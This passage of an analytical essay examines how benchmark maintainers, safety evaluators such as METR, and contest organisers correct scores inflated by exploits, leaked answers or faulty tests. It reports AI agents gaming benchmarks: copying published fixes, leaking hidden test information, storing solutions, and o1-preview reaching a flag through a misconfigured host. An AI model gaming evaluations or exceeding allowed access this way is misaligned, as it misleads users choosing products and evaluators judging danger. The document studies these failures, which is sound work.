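The choice of treatment mattered much more here than the usual statistical disputes about time horizons. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, whereas recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% when METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a large systematic error in the human completion times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the rate at which horizons double hardly changed under any variation tested. A trend across many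 models can stay much the same despite errors that make a single model's figure useless, though a steady rise in exploiting would affect the trend too.

METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous, so it turned instead to benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend. These led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR's summary does not discuss whether exploits had inflated OpenAI's scores too. If they had, that would strengthen the conclusion, because the scores were not alarming even when inflated.

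The difficulty remains. METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that measuring those capabilities is becoming harder.

### Which error costs more

When people use a score to choose a product, overstating it usually does more harm than understating it. A customer who picks a model for its 87% will probably use it on bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so the model will have no answer on the web to copy. Overstatement also hurts competitors whose models looked up fewer answers. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 came ninth in the standard harness and Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting came fifteenth. In the sealed harness, Opus 4.6 rose to eighth and Composer 2.5 fell to last.

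Such reversals are likely wherever models exploit tasks at different rates, and the differences can be very large. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan that invite agents to game 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The scenarios are designed to test for reward hacking, so the rates on an ordinary benchmark may be quite different. Still, a leaderboard that counted exploits would favour Gemini 3.8 Flash, while one that zeroed them could rank it below models that are worse at the actual work.

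A test for dangerous capability, by contrast, is meant to show whether a model might be able to do something harmful, so the evaluator wants a figure that the model's real ability is unlikely to exceed. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said it aimed to "upper bound" the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the following six months. Underestimating ability is the worse error here because it could lead a developer to release a model without the precautions it needs.

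Zeroing is a poor fit for that purpose, because a model that exploits more will look less capable and therefore safer. METR's standard treatment put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, below Claude Mythos Preview, which had reached at least 16 hours. Counting Sol's exploits would have put it far ahead. Some unknown part of Sol's apparent weakness came from METR failing attempts that the model might have completed honestly.

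An exploit can also be evidence of skill. Finding a bug in a test environment and using it to extract hidden code is close to what a human attacker does, so if the test is about hacking, recording only a failure discards some of the most relevant evidence in the transcript. How much skill an exploit shows depends on what it required. Opus 4.8 Max needed little more than a web search to find a published fix, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had to design submissions that would leak information about tests it could not see. Neither exploit proves that the model could have done the original task, so it makes sense to record the skill separately and not as a pass.

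Counting every exploit as a success gives a safety evaluator a cautious figure, but the figure may be too high to be useful. Counting this way can also push scores closer to the test's maximum, leaving little room to measure stronger models. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper bound on the model's ability and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. A test will reach this limit sooner if exploits count as passes.

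Often the evaluator can avoid choosing a single treatment, because the true score lies between *s* and *s* + *e* and the decision may be the same across that range. If a model would count as dangerous at 90%, the evaluator doesn't need to re-run anything when the model reaches only 60% with every exploit counted, or when it passes 90% on honest successes alone. Similarly, one model is safely ahead of another if its honest successes exceed the other's total with exploits included. For Opus 4.8 Max the range runs from 32% to 87%, so many decisions would change within it and the evaluator would have to re-run the exploited attempts.

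If a re-run is impossible, evaluators can choose an estimate within the range by weighing the harm of understating the score against the harm of overstating it. If understating a dangerous capability by one point does nine times as much harm as overstating it by one point, the estimate that minimises expected harm is the one the evaluator thinks the true score has only a 10% chance of exceeding. For a product ranking where overstating does nine times as much harm, it is the one the evaluator thinks the true score has a 90% chance of exceeding. The two evaluators could start from the same transcripts and the same beliefs about *q* and still be right to publish different numbers. Readers can make this choice for themselves only if the evaluator publishes *s* and *e* separately, as well as the final score.

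## How benchmark maintainers have corrected published results

People have often used a benchmark's scores before its maintainers discover a flaw. On a website for investors, for example, OpenBlock Labs (2025) cited its agent OB-1's second place on Terminal-Bench. A correction therefore has to serve both readers who relied on the old score and those seeing the leaderboard for the first time. Maintainers have corrected results in very different ways, partly because a flaw can affect anywhere from a few attempts to thousands of results.

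### Zeroing attempts and removing entries

Terminal-Bench first had to correct an OB-1 result in September 2025, after OpenBlock submitted a run that seemed to take first place. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the run allowed 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks have a five-minute limit. This gave OB-1 more time on 75 tasks, less on three, and the same amount on two. The maintainers provided a command that ran the benchmark with the correct limits, but had to clarify their documentation afterwards.

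The benchmark's maintainers assumed OpenBlock had made an honest mistake and replaced its score with a footnote until it resubmitted. A day after announcing this, they reported that OpenBlock had resubmitted and that OB-1 was first again. This confirmed the original ranking, which could not have been verified without a new run.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 removed the OB-1 and Pilot entries but kept ForgeCode's, rescoring the affected attempts to zero. The difference depended partly on blame and partly on how much of each entry was still usable. The maintainers could identify the ForgeCode attempts that had copied an answer, so they could correct those and keep the rest. Pilot had brought the tests for every task, so none of its attempts was clean, even if that was an accident. OB-1 had solutions stored inside it, so readers could not tell which of its passes, if any, were honest.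 Both companies needed to run a clean agent to get a meaningful score, though the notice mentions an invitation to resubmit only for Pilot.

Removal is a far heavier penalty than zeroing. The current version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has 89 tasks, and its run command makes five attempts at each, so zeroing one attempt lowers the score by 0.22 percentage points. A few zeroed attempts can still change a company's rank. In mid-2026, the top two entries on the 2.1 leaderboard scored 83.8% and 83.1%, so zeroing four of the leader's 445 attempts would have put it second. But each score had a margin of error of more than a point, so their order was already uncertain.

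Terminal-Bench published its definitions of cheating and reward hacking after finding these cases, in the notice that listed them. The notice cites no earlier rule against downloading solutions, and agents had internet access, so ForgeCode may not have broken any written rule.

Under Terminal-Bench's new policy, submitters must supply the transcript of every passing attempt. A judge model checks the transcripts for reward hacking, and submitters can contest its findings. Terminal-Bench also promised to publish the judge so that companies could check their runs before uploading them. This would help honest companies find problems early, but a dishonest one could keep adjusting its agent until the judge found nothing. Terminal-Bench did not explain who rules on challenges or what evidence would overturn a finding, even though a handful of attempts can decide first place.

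The notice omits ForgeCode's old score and the number of attempts zeroed. Anyone who had quoted the old score could tell from the notice that it was too high, but not by how much.

### Keeping the score with a warning

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body that publishes computer speed benchmarks, left a much larger set of doubtful results in place. Its CPU2017 benchmark times a collection of real programs, and server makers use the scores in their marketing. Whoever runs the test also supplies the compiler, the software that translates the programs into instructions for the processor.

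SPEC wants its scores to reflect the speed gains from good compilers, but its run rules require any optimisation to also improve a wider class of programs than the benchmark contains (SPEC, 2020). SPEC acknowledges that it can be hard to draw an exact line between a legitimate optimisation that happens to help the benchmark and one that targets it.

SPEC ruled that a version of Intel's compiler had improperly used advance knowledge of the benchmark's code and data to speed up a single program, which converts XML documents into other formats. In early 2024 SPEC added a note about this to the affected results, including a score of 282 that SPEC (2023) had published for a server made by xFusion. According to the note, SPEC "will no longer publish results using this optimization" and has left this one in its database "for historical reference".

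In February 2024, ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reported SPEC's notes on the results. A day later, ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* raised the number of flagged results to more than 2,500, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* put it above 2,600.

"Invalidates" is stronger than SPEC's own wording. SPEC doesn't call the results invalid or non-compliant in the note, although it has a formal category for non-compliant results. Its *Non-Compliant Results History* lists graphics results in that category, including some that companies such as IBM had volunteered. The distinction matters to anyone using the scores because SPEC's fair-use rules endorse comparisons between compliant results, and the note leaves it unclear whether xFusion's 282 still qualifies.

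The note gives no corrected score either, so readers have to estimate one. The overall score is a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten programs' speed ratios, so making one program *f* times as fast multiplies the score by *f*^(1/10). Club386's *Intel is accused of cheating its CPU performance but not by AMD* reports that the hardware site Phoronix estimated the gain at about 4% on the kind of test xFusion ran. A 4% gain would require the XML program to run about 48% faster, since 1.04^10 ≈ 1.48. Dividing 282 by 1.04 gives a corrected score of about 271. Phoronix estimated a gain of about 9% on CPU2017's other integer test, which times single tasks. That would require the XML program to run more than twice as fast.

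ServeTheHome found further evidence by comparing an annotated result with one from a newer server whose compiler lacked the optimisation. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but slower on the XML one. The servers also differed in other ways, but none that would obviously slow down that one program.

SPEC's rules would have allowed it to demand new tests, but redoing thousands of results would have taken a great deal of work. Many came from companies such as Dell and HPE, which had used Intel's compiler but not written it. Adding a warning note instead avoided punishing them for Intel's choice. The note did much less for makers of competing machines. ServeTheHome saw no AMD results among those with the note, so AMD's scores had been listed alongside inflated ones. The warning also came late, after Intel had dropped the optimisation from newer versions of the compiler and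 xFusion's score had been public for about nine months.

### Adding the missing entry

LMArena's dispute with Meta in April 2025 concerned which version of a model had been ranked, not a fault in the scoring. LMArena ranks chatbots by showing people two answers and asking which they prefer. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", in a passage quoted in a comment on the AI commentator Zvi's blog. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, that version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many users assumed it was the model Meta had released to the public.

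The votes were real, and the score fairly measured the experimental model that Meta entered. The mistake was to treat it as a score for the public model. The usual remedies don't fit this case well. Rescoring the votes to zero would have made no sense, because people had preferred that model's answers and Meta had disclosed, though not very clearly, that it was experimental.

LMArena's rules were also unclear. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena then updated the policy.

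LMArena added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard without announcing that it was withdrawing the old score. The public version placed below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers in them as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

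This was a sensible remedy. Adding the public model gave readers the score they had wanted, and the released comparisons let them judge what voters had been rewarding. The remedy depended on LMArena being able to test the public version itself, and it could not change Meta's announcement, which gave the 1417 score without the public model's lower one.

### Publishing a corrected score

Anthropic corrected its own BrowseComp results in 2026. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions that a model must search the web to answer, so a model can get one right by finding a page that leaks the answer. Anthropic already checked for this, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that an improved check in March found cases the original check had missed.

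| Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp | Original | Newly flagged | Treatment | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 83.97% | 3 | Marked wrong | 83.73% |
| Several agents together | 86.81% | 11 | Re-run with the leaks blocked | 86.57% |

Both scores fell by 0.24 points, though Anthropic corrected them differently. In the single-agent test, it marked all three answers wrong. In the multi-agent test, it re-ran the eleven flagged questions, and the model got eight right without the leaks. Marking all eleven wrong would have lowered the multi-agent score to about 85.9%.

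Eight out of eleven is close to the three quarters estimated earlier for Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, though eleven questions are too few to establish a rate. The re-run was also slightly harsh because it repeated only the passes, which can lower a score but never raise it. A model may fail by chance on a hard question it answered correctly the first time.

These changes are tiny, and how Anthropic recorded them matters more than their size. The changelog at the front of the document gives the old score, the new score and the reason for the change. Anthropic also discloses there that it applied the improved check only to the best-scoring single-agent configuration. An earlier entry records a similar correction to the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, from 53.1% to 53.0%.

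Anthropic could make these changes quickly because it controlled the evaluation and no other company lost anything. But a developer that voluntarily corrects its scores can look slightly worse than a competitor that never checks for leaked answers and keeps its full score. A maintainer would avoid this problem by applying the same check to every model.

Applying a better check to every submission can change a leaderboard's rankings even when nobody has exploited a flaw. Yu and colleagues rechecked the repairs that agents had already submitted to SWE-bench. They had a language model write extra tests, then ran them on both the agent's repair and the human programmer's fix. When the repair and the fix behaved differently, two of the researchers examined the code and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

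One of the bugs was in seaborn, a library for drawing charts, where a function needed to handle missing data. The original test covered only rows in which both the x and y values were missing. An IBM agent's repair passed this test but failed with an error when only the x value was missing. The repair was incomplete, but the agent had not tricked the test.

Yu and colleagues also fixed the program that read test results from the logs. It had sometimes mistaken a line of description for the name of a test, and this had let further wrong repairs through. They then recalculated two of SWE-bench's leaderboards as they stood on 15 December 2024:

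| Leaderboard | Tasks | Entries compared | Wrong repairs that had passed | Entries whose rank changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 44 | 176 | 18 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 45 | 169 | 11 |

Entries on each leaderboard had about four wrong repairs on average, and removing them lowered the average score by 1.3 points on Lite and by less than one point on Verified. These small errors changed many ranks because the entries' scores were close together and some entries had more errors than others. On Verified, Amazon's agent had led with 55%, followed by the agent devlo with 54.2%. Removing seven wrong repairs from Amazon's total and three from devlo's left them tied for first at 53.6%.

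Generating tests for the recalculation was inexpensive, at an average cost of $1.60 per task, and running them took 300 hours of computing time. But the recalculation examined only repairs that had passed, so an agent that had written a good repair and failed a bad test received no credit for it. It was also the researchers' own exercise, not an official correction. If maintainers publish a similar correction, they should state plainly that the tests were at fault. Otherwise, a reader who sees Amazon lose its sole lead might well assume that Amazon cheated.

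### Starting a new series

A maintainer can also leave the old scores unchanged and start a new series under a new version number. Epoch AI did this with its own runs of SWE-bench Verified. It released its overhaul as version 2.0.0 in February 2026, and its default graph now shows only results from that version onwards.

Over the following month Epoch AI made three smaller updates, numbered 2.0.1 to 2.0.3, which it did not expect to change existing scores. One fixed a bug in counting the tokens that Google's models used for reasoning. The fix didn't require new runs, because Epoch AI had not yet evaluated any of the affected models on the new set-up. Readers can therefore use the version numbers to see which results are comparable, provided Epoch AI is right that the small updates made no difference.

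A maintainer can release a new version without accusing anyone, which suits a case like this, where Epoch AI ran the tests itself and no submitter had broken a rule. The drawback is that models Epoch AI did not re-run disappear from the default graph, and readers can't convert their old scores to the new scale because Epoch AI changed several things at once.

Terminal-Bench (2026) also gave version 2.1 a separate leaderboard after repairing 28 tasks. One repaired task had asked for a database query in one dialect of SQL, while its tests expected another. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, improved by 12.1% on the new version. On a combined leaderboard, readers could easily have mistaken that for an improvement in the model. By comparison, the gap between first and second place on version 2.1 is 0.7 points.

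SPEC goes further and forbids comparisons between major releases of the same benchmark, with certain historical exceptions. This rule now affects the results with the Intel note, because SPEC retired CPU2017 on 17 November 2026 after releasing its successor, CPU 2026.

A new version of a benchmark doesn't show which of the old scores were wrong. Valid and inflated results remain together in the old series, and someone who looks them up later may not know there was a problem. Maintainers who start a new series because of an exploit therefore still need to put a warning on the old one.

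### What each remedy costs readers

Anyone who has cited a score needs to know whether it is still valid and, if not, what to cite instead. Some maintainers made this much clearer than others.

| Correction | Old score | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: ForgeCode | Not given in the notice | Rescored entry |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: OB-1 and Pilot | Taken off the leaderboard | None without a new submission |
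| SPEC: results using Intel's compiler | Still shown, with a warning | None |
| LMArena: experimental Maverick | No withdrawal announced | Separate score for the public model |
| Anthropic: BrowseComp | Shown in the changelog | Corrected score |
| Epoch AI: SWE-bench Verified | Off the default graph | New runs of key models |

Adding a warning to a published result disrupts citations less than other corrections do. A reader who looks up xFusion's result of 282 will find both the number and the reason to doubt it. But they have to estimate the size of the error, as Phoronix did, and most readers of a server advertisement won't. A warning is reasonable when the error is small and re-testing would be expensive. It would be a poor remedy for an entry like OB-1's on Terminal-Bench 2.0, because the maintainers could not say, within useful limits, how much of the score was false.

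Rescoring gives readers a number to use, but it makes citations of the old score look like mistakes. If the maintainer doesn't publish the old score, readers can't tell whether a writer misquoted it or the leaderboard changed. Claims about rank are especially likely to become wrong. An article that called Amazon's agent the sole leader on SWE-bench Verified would be wrong under the recalculated scores, and so would one that put devlo second, even though devlo's score barely changed.

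Removing a result harms readers the most because it leaves them with nothing to cite. It also affects people who used the removed agent only as a point of comparison. OB-1's removal in September 2025 did little harm because a valid score followed so quickly. When no resubmission follows, the gap is permanent, though that is still better than continuing to publish a score that might reflect only stored answers.

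Versioning a benchmark keeps old citations accurate if they include the version number. But readers can't directly compare an older model's score with a newer model's score on the new version unless someone has rerun the older model. This will affect companies and researchers who follow progress over several years more than customers choosing between current models.

Many of the problems with every remedy come from poor records, which are easy to improve. Anthropic needed only a few lines to give the old figure, the new one and the reason. Terminal-Bench could have done the same for ForgeCode by adding the two scores and the number of zeroed attempts. A maintainer who removes an entry can still keep a page with the old score crossed out and an explanation beneath it. SPEC put its warnings on the original result pages, where someone checking an old reference is most likely to see them.

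## How capture-the-flag competitions treat unintended solutions

Organisers of capture-the-flag contests usually accept an unintended solution and let the team keep its points. Benchmark maintainers usually regard a pass won through an exploit as a false result, even when they leave it on the leaderboard. They differ mainly because contests and benchmarks test different skills.

### Why an unexpected route can earn the points

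Most online contests consist of separate challenges in categories such as cryptography and web security. According to rCTF's *Running a successful CTF*, a guide for organisers, a typical contest lasts 24 or 48 hours and has two to six challenges per category. Each challenge is a program, website or set of files with a weakness that leads to the flag.

A challenge's author plans a route to the flag, but the contest tests whether people can find weaknesses that a program's author overlooked. A team that finds a different route has therefore often done the intended task.

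hxp's *Code Blue CTF Quals 2018* (2018) describes a good example. The program in this challenge compared a player's guess with the flag, one character at a time. At the first wrong character it stopped and printed the guess back, using a function that treated certain codes in the text as commands to print values from memory. The player discovered that one of those values was the character that had just failed to match. By ending each guess with an unusual marker character, the player could tell whether everything before the marker was correct. If it was, the first mismatch was the marker itself. A short script then tried every possible character in each position until it had the whole flag. The author confirmed that this was not the intended solution, but the player had found a real weakness and built a working attack on it.

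A model that copies a bug fix from a project's git history has shown no comparable skill. The closest equivalent in a capture-the-flag contest would be a player submitting a flag that the organisers left in a public file by mistake.

Some cases fall in between. Zeni (2025) wrote a challenge about a hacked computer, with one flag for working out how the intruder kept access to it. Players were supposed to inspect the running processes. Some just opened the folder of programs that run at startup, found the only suspicious file there and submitted the flag. Zeni blamed the design of the challenge and wrote that these players had "completely outplayed this flag". The route was easy, but a real investigator would probably look in that folder too, so the players had arguably answered the question.

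### Revenge challenges

rCTF is free software for running these contests, and the security company OtterSec maintains both the software and the guide. An older version of rCTF's *During the CTF*, the chapter on running a live event, advises organisers not to edit a challenge once any team has solved it, even if another team later finds an unintended solution. They can instead release a repaired copy, known as a "revenge" challenge, which carries its own points. The current rCTF chapter says more directly that organisers usually accept the unintended solution, because "penalizing creativity isn't fair" to those who put in the effort. It suggests a revenge version only if the shortcut makes the challenge trivial, for example when a configuration error exposes the flag.

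The advice covers repairing a challenge during the contest as well as changing scores already awarded, because a repair can also be unfair. Early teams would keep points from an easy route that later teams could no longer use. A repair could also ruin the work of a team that was halfway to a solution. The current chapter makes an exception for challenges that are fundamentally broken.

When organisers release a revenge challenge, a team that hasn't solved the original can compare the two versions, see what the organisers repaired, and use the flaw to collect the original's points. rCTF's *Challenges*, a chapter on common mistakes, recommends encrypting the new version's source code with the original flag as the password, so that only teams that have solved the original can make the comparison. The other teams lose little, since anyone able to solve the repaired version could solve the original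 in the same way and get the password. But encryption can't hide that a revenge version exists, so every team can infer that the original probably has a shortcut.

The older chapter also warns that the extra points can give one challenge too much weight. Suppose the original and the revenge version are worth 500 points each. A team that solved the original as intended can probably reuse its method and earn 1,000. A team that took the shortcut keeps its 500 but has to do the harder work to earn the rest. Releasing a revenge version is attractive because it separates these two teams without taking points from either. But a third team that solved an equally hard challenge in another category gets only 500.

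The scoring formula can also change the value of an unintended solution without anyone making a ruling. *Introducing rCTF v2* (Arsenii, Jason T. and Stepan, 2026) lists six formulas that organisers can choose from. Under some of them, a challenge loses value as more teams solve it, so a widely discovered shortcut reduces the points of everyone who solved the challenge, including teams that used the intended solution. Another formula bases the value on how long the challenge went unsolved, so one team's quick shortcut could lower the value of a hard challenge for every team.

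A repaired challenge may still have an unintended solution. The Code Blue challenge that hxp's player solved was called "something revenge", and "revenge" usually means that the organisers have re-released a challenge after closing an unintended route. If it meant that here, the player had found another one.

### Where contests draw the line

Published rules on unintended solutions vary. Under EverSec's *Competition Rules* (2026), for a contest at the security conference Cackalacky Con, players should solve challenges as designed. Those who find an unintended solution should "feel free to use it" and then report it to the organisers. GCU's *Competition Rules* list "exploiting unintended solutions or vulnerabilities in the infrastructure" as grounds for immediate disqualification.

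GCU's wording is ambiguous. If "in the infrastructure" applies to both halves of the phrase, the rule protects only the organisers' systems and is compatible with EverSec's. If it applies only to the vulnerabilities, a team can be disqualified for any unintended solution. The first reading is more likely, because the next sentence requires anyone who finds a vulnerability to report it immediately. That requirement would make little sense for the challenges in a contest about finding vulnerabilities. Still, a cautious player might give up a legitimate solution for fear of the second reading.

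EverSec's rules have a similar problem. A separate rule tells players to report "clearly unintentional" bugs and not exploit them, but nearly every unintended solution exploits such a bug. The two rules are consistent only if the second applies to the systems around the challenges and not to the challenges themselves.

Most contests prohibit attacks on their own infrastructure. EverSec bans attacks on the scoreboard, the registration system and the hosting platform unless a challenge explicitly includes them. Another contest, in its *Rules*, limits players to attacking the challenge instances assigned to them and asks them to report platform bugs privately. OpenAI's o1-preview, which got a flag through a misconfigured host, would have broken this kind of rule.

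Attacking the scoreboard or the servers is off limits, even though it may take more skill than the challenges do, because someone who controls them can collect points for challenges they haven't solved. The scores then no longer show reliably who solved what. Other teams can also be harmed. The rCTF chapter on common mistakes warns that on a shared server without proper isolation, one team can alter the program under attack or shut it down for everybody. The boundary is still hard to locate on such a server, because many challenges require players to run their own code on the organisers' machine. A team that has legitimately done so may need only one more command to reach files outside the challenge.

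Organisers of programming contests are stricter about exploiting the scorer. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in which school students write programs that a grader runs on hidden test data, changed its cheating rule after a student was suspected of "playing the grader". According to notes from an IOI meeting, the change stops contestants from using repeated submissions to learn about the test data and then writing code that recognises it. There were objections, and the organisers admitted that the wording was imperfect. Working out a hidden program's behaviour from its responses would be a good way to capture a flag, as hxp's player did, but at the Olympiad it replaces the algorithm that the contestant was supposed to write.

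### Lost flags at DEF CON

Organisers also make mistakes that deny a team the chance to win points, which raises the question of whether to award those points afterwards. In the attack-and-defence finals at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, every team runs the same vulnerable programs, called services. Each team repairs its own copies while attacking its rivals' copies to steal their flags, which the organisers keep replacing.

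In 2018, Order of the Overflow ran the finals for the first time and made two serious errors. For two days, its scoring program miscalculated the points for defence. The organisers showed the team captains the faulty code and corrected the scores. On the last day, the captain of DEFKOR00T told them that his team had been successfully attacking a service for about 45 minutes but getting only flags full of zeroes. The organisers fixed the fault, and DEFKOR00T became the first team to capture real flags from that service, but it got nothing for the lost time. The group wrote in its *DC 28 CTF Postmortem* that "we couldn't retroactively go back and give teams flags".

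It was reasonable to decide the two cases differently. In the first, the organisers had a record of what every team had done and only the arithmetic was wrong, so rescoring gave each team what the rules had promised. In the second, they would have had to guess how the game would have gone without the fault. They could have credited DEFKOR00T with flags at the rate it captured them after the fix, but its rivals might have noticed that they were losing flags and repaired the service sooner.

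The 2020 finals, held online, had a worse fault. One service gave out expired flags for hours during the last shift because two versions of its configuration had been merged badly. The team PPP complained, but the organisers thought it was asking about a feature that was working as designed. They found the fault more than an hour later, after further reports from A\*0\*E. A\*0\*E went on to win by a narrow margin, and some players were angry.

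The organisers apologised but let the result stand. They argued that if the service had worked, it would have worked for everyone, so no team could say where it would have finished. They recalled that in their first year a team had complained publicly about a faulty service, although it had not been the first to develop an attack on it and was almost certainly not the worst affected. This is a good argument against moving any particular team up, but a much weaker defence of the recorded ranking, because it would apply equally to an error of any size. The organisers' decision is easier to defend because the fault seems to have directly harmed A\*0\*E as well as PPP, so there was no obvious direction in which to correct the result.

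The organisers also punished one team by mistake. One challenge prohibited teams from obfuscating their repaired programs, meaning deliberately making the code hard to read. After a complaint and a superficial check, the organisers cut off the team Tea Deliverers for about six minutes, roughly one round of the game. The team had used a common compression tool that is easy to reverse, and the organisers later told the team that this tool was allowed. They concluded that they should have asked the team before blocking it.

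### The CODEGATE disqualification

A flag proves that somebody solved a challenge but not who did, which is one reason some contests restrict outside help. EverSec, for example, tells players not to let AI solve challenges autonomously. Debono, in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, complains that new models can solve a novel challenge in one attempt. In 2016, a dispute about human helpers decided the finals of CODEGATE, a contest in Seoul with about $55,000 in prizes.

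LC↯BC's *CODEGATEgate* (2016) gives the disqualified team's account. Ten minutes before the end, LC↯BC submitted a flag that took it to 3,761 points, ahead of PPP's 3,570. A minute later the organisers demanded to see the attack it had used. The team replied that the member who had solved the challenge was asleep in Russia, where it was nearly four in the morning. After the contest ended, the organisers announced LC↯BC as the winner. They then asked the teams whether remote help was acceptable, and the teams voted seven to three against it. Five minutes later the organisers disqualified LC↯BC. The team says the organisers admitted that no rule prohibited remote help and did not answer its emails afterwards.

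The organisers appear to have published no detailed defence, so most of the case against LC↯BC comes from other players. A player from another team pointed out on CTFtime (2016), a website that lists and rates these contests, that CODEGATE's general rules limited teams to four players in the finals. LC↯BC had four people in Seoul and two more connected remotely. The team replied that it had seen only the rules on the contest's scoreboard site, which did not mention a limit. It thought the general rules might be out of date because they listed different bonus points.

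Several players considered the ban on remote help too obvious to need writing down. Members of HackingForSoju, another finalist, said they always limited their discussions at such events to people on site. PPP, which became the winner, said it did the same unless the rules explicitly allowed outside help, but declined to comment on the decision because of its conflict of interest. However, DEF CON's organisers had openly allowed remote players, and three of the ten votes at CODEGATE were in favour.

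LC↯BC also disclosed that it had gained full control of every game server through an outdated operating system and a password the organisers had reused. It said it could have claimed every flag but had submitted only those it solved properly, and it published its solutions. Some commenters suspected, without offering evidence, that the team had stolen the decisive flag and needed time to write a convincing attack. The team's control of the servers made the suspicion hard to dismiss. One commenter said that breaking into the servers without reporting it should have been enough for disqualification. Under rules like EverSec's, it might well have been, but it was not the reason the organisers gave.

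The organisers had a reasonable case on the rule but handled it badly. A team that brings four people to a final with four seats should at least ask before adding two more. However, the organisers asked only LC↯BC for its attack, as far as the published accounts show, and the teams they polled included rivals that stood to gain a place. Announcing the winner first made the reversal worse. The dispute also hurt teams that had done nothing wrong. A CTFtime maintainer, whom another player believed to be on LC↯BC's roster, cut the contest's weight in the worldwide team ranking from 30 to zero while waiting for a final scoreboard. The contest's page still shows a weight of zero and no ranking points for any of the nine remaining teams.

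rCTF's model rules avoid this dispute by setting no limit on team size, on the grounds that organisers can't easily enforce one.

### Codeforces and PetFinder

Outside security, Codeforces runs programming contests in which a program must give the right output on a set of hidden tests. Participants can also "hack" one another's programs by supplying an input on which they fail. MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, announced an extension called uphacking, which lets participants in the top division hack any program submitted to almost any contest for a week after it ends. Each successful test joins the set for future attempts. A practice attempt that fails the new test has its verdict changed to "hacked", but an official contest entry keeps its original verdict.

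Codeforces therefore corrects its tests for future submissions but leaves past results unchanged. One user noticed this when a previously accepted program failed on resubmission in a virtual contest, which simulates the original. Others asked for a clearer mark on entries that had passed only the old tests.

Codeforces does change official results when the original judging was incomplete. A user called djm03178 pointed out that a contest's final tests omitted six successful hacks made during the contest, and predicted that at least a few hundred programs would fail once they were added. The organiser had clicked the button to add them but forgotten a later step. He apologised, fixed the mistake and said that ratings would be updated. As with DEF CON's arithmetic error, the correction applied the existing rules, under which those tests should already have counted. Uphacking tests differ because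 they did not exist when the contest ended.

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning contests, corrected a result much later. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, offered prizes for predicting how quickly animals would find homes. A team called BestPetting won $10,000 with a score of 0.912 out of 1. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that nine months later Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth, found test answers hidden in BestPetting's code while helping the charity use the winning programs. The team had probably scraped the answers from Kaggle or PetFinder.my. It hid them behind layers of functions with dull names and, according to PetFinder.my's founder, used only some of them to keep the score "realistic". Minixhofer calculated that without the stolen answers the team would have scored about 0.43 and come around 100th.

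The team lost its win, and Kaggle permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, the member it considered mainly responsible. Pleskov apologised and said he would return the prize money.

Elapsed time doesn't explain why these organisers acted differently, since Codeforces preserves results that fail within days and Kaggle overturned one after nine months. The strength of the evidence doesn't explain it either, since Codeforces preserves results even though a new test can show conclusively that an entry is wrong and takes almost no effort to run.

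A better explanation is that the Codeforces entrants submitted their own work to the tests that everyone faced. If those tests had been stronger during the contest, some entrants would have seen their programs fail and fixed them. Failing the programs afterwards would deny entrants that chance and leave every ranking provisional for a week. BestPetting had answers that its rivals lacked and deliberately hid them, so removing its entry restored the other teams to the places they would have held without the fraud. PetFinder.my also had a practical reason to act, because it wanted to use the winning program on new animals, for which there were no stored answers.

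Organisers who find leaked answers while a contest is still running can more simply void every submission, issue new data and let everyone enter again, so that they don't have to decide who cheated. The host of another Kaggle contest did this in response to suspected malpractice, according to a participant's forum post, *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition*. The participant suspected that people were soon exploiting the new data in the same way.

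## The case for letting results stand

Codeforces leaves an official result alone even when a later test proves the program wrong. The general argument for doing this runs as follows:

1. Participants can follow only the rules they could have known when they acted.
2. They spend time and money in reliance on those rules.
3. An evaluator who changes the rules after seeing the results can use the change to favour someone.
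4. Therefore a result that was valid under the published task definition should stand, and the evaluator should repair the task for future attempts only.

Lawyers have long argued about each of these steps, because courts and legislatures face a similar choice when a law turns out to be defective.

### Rules that nobody could have followed

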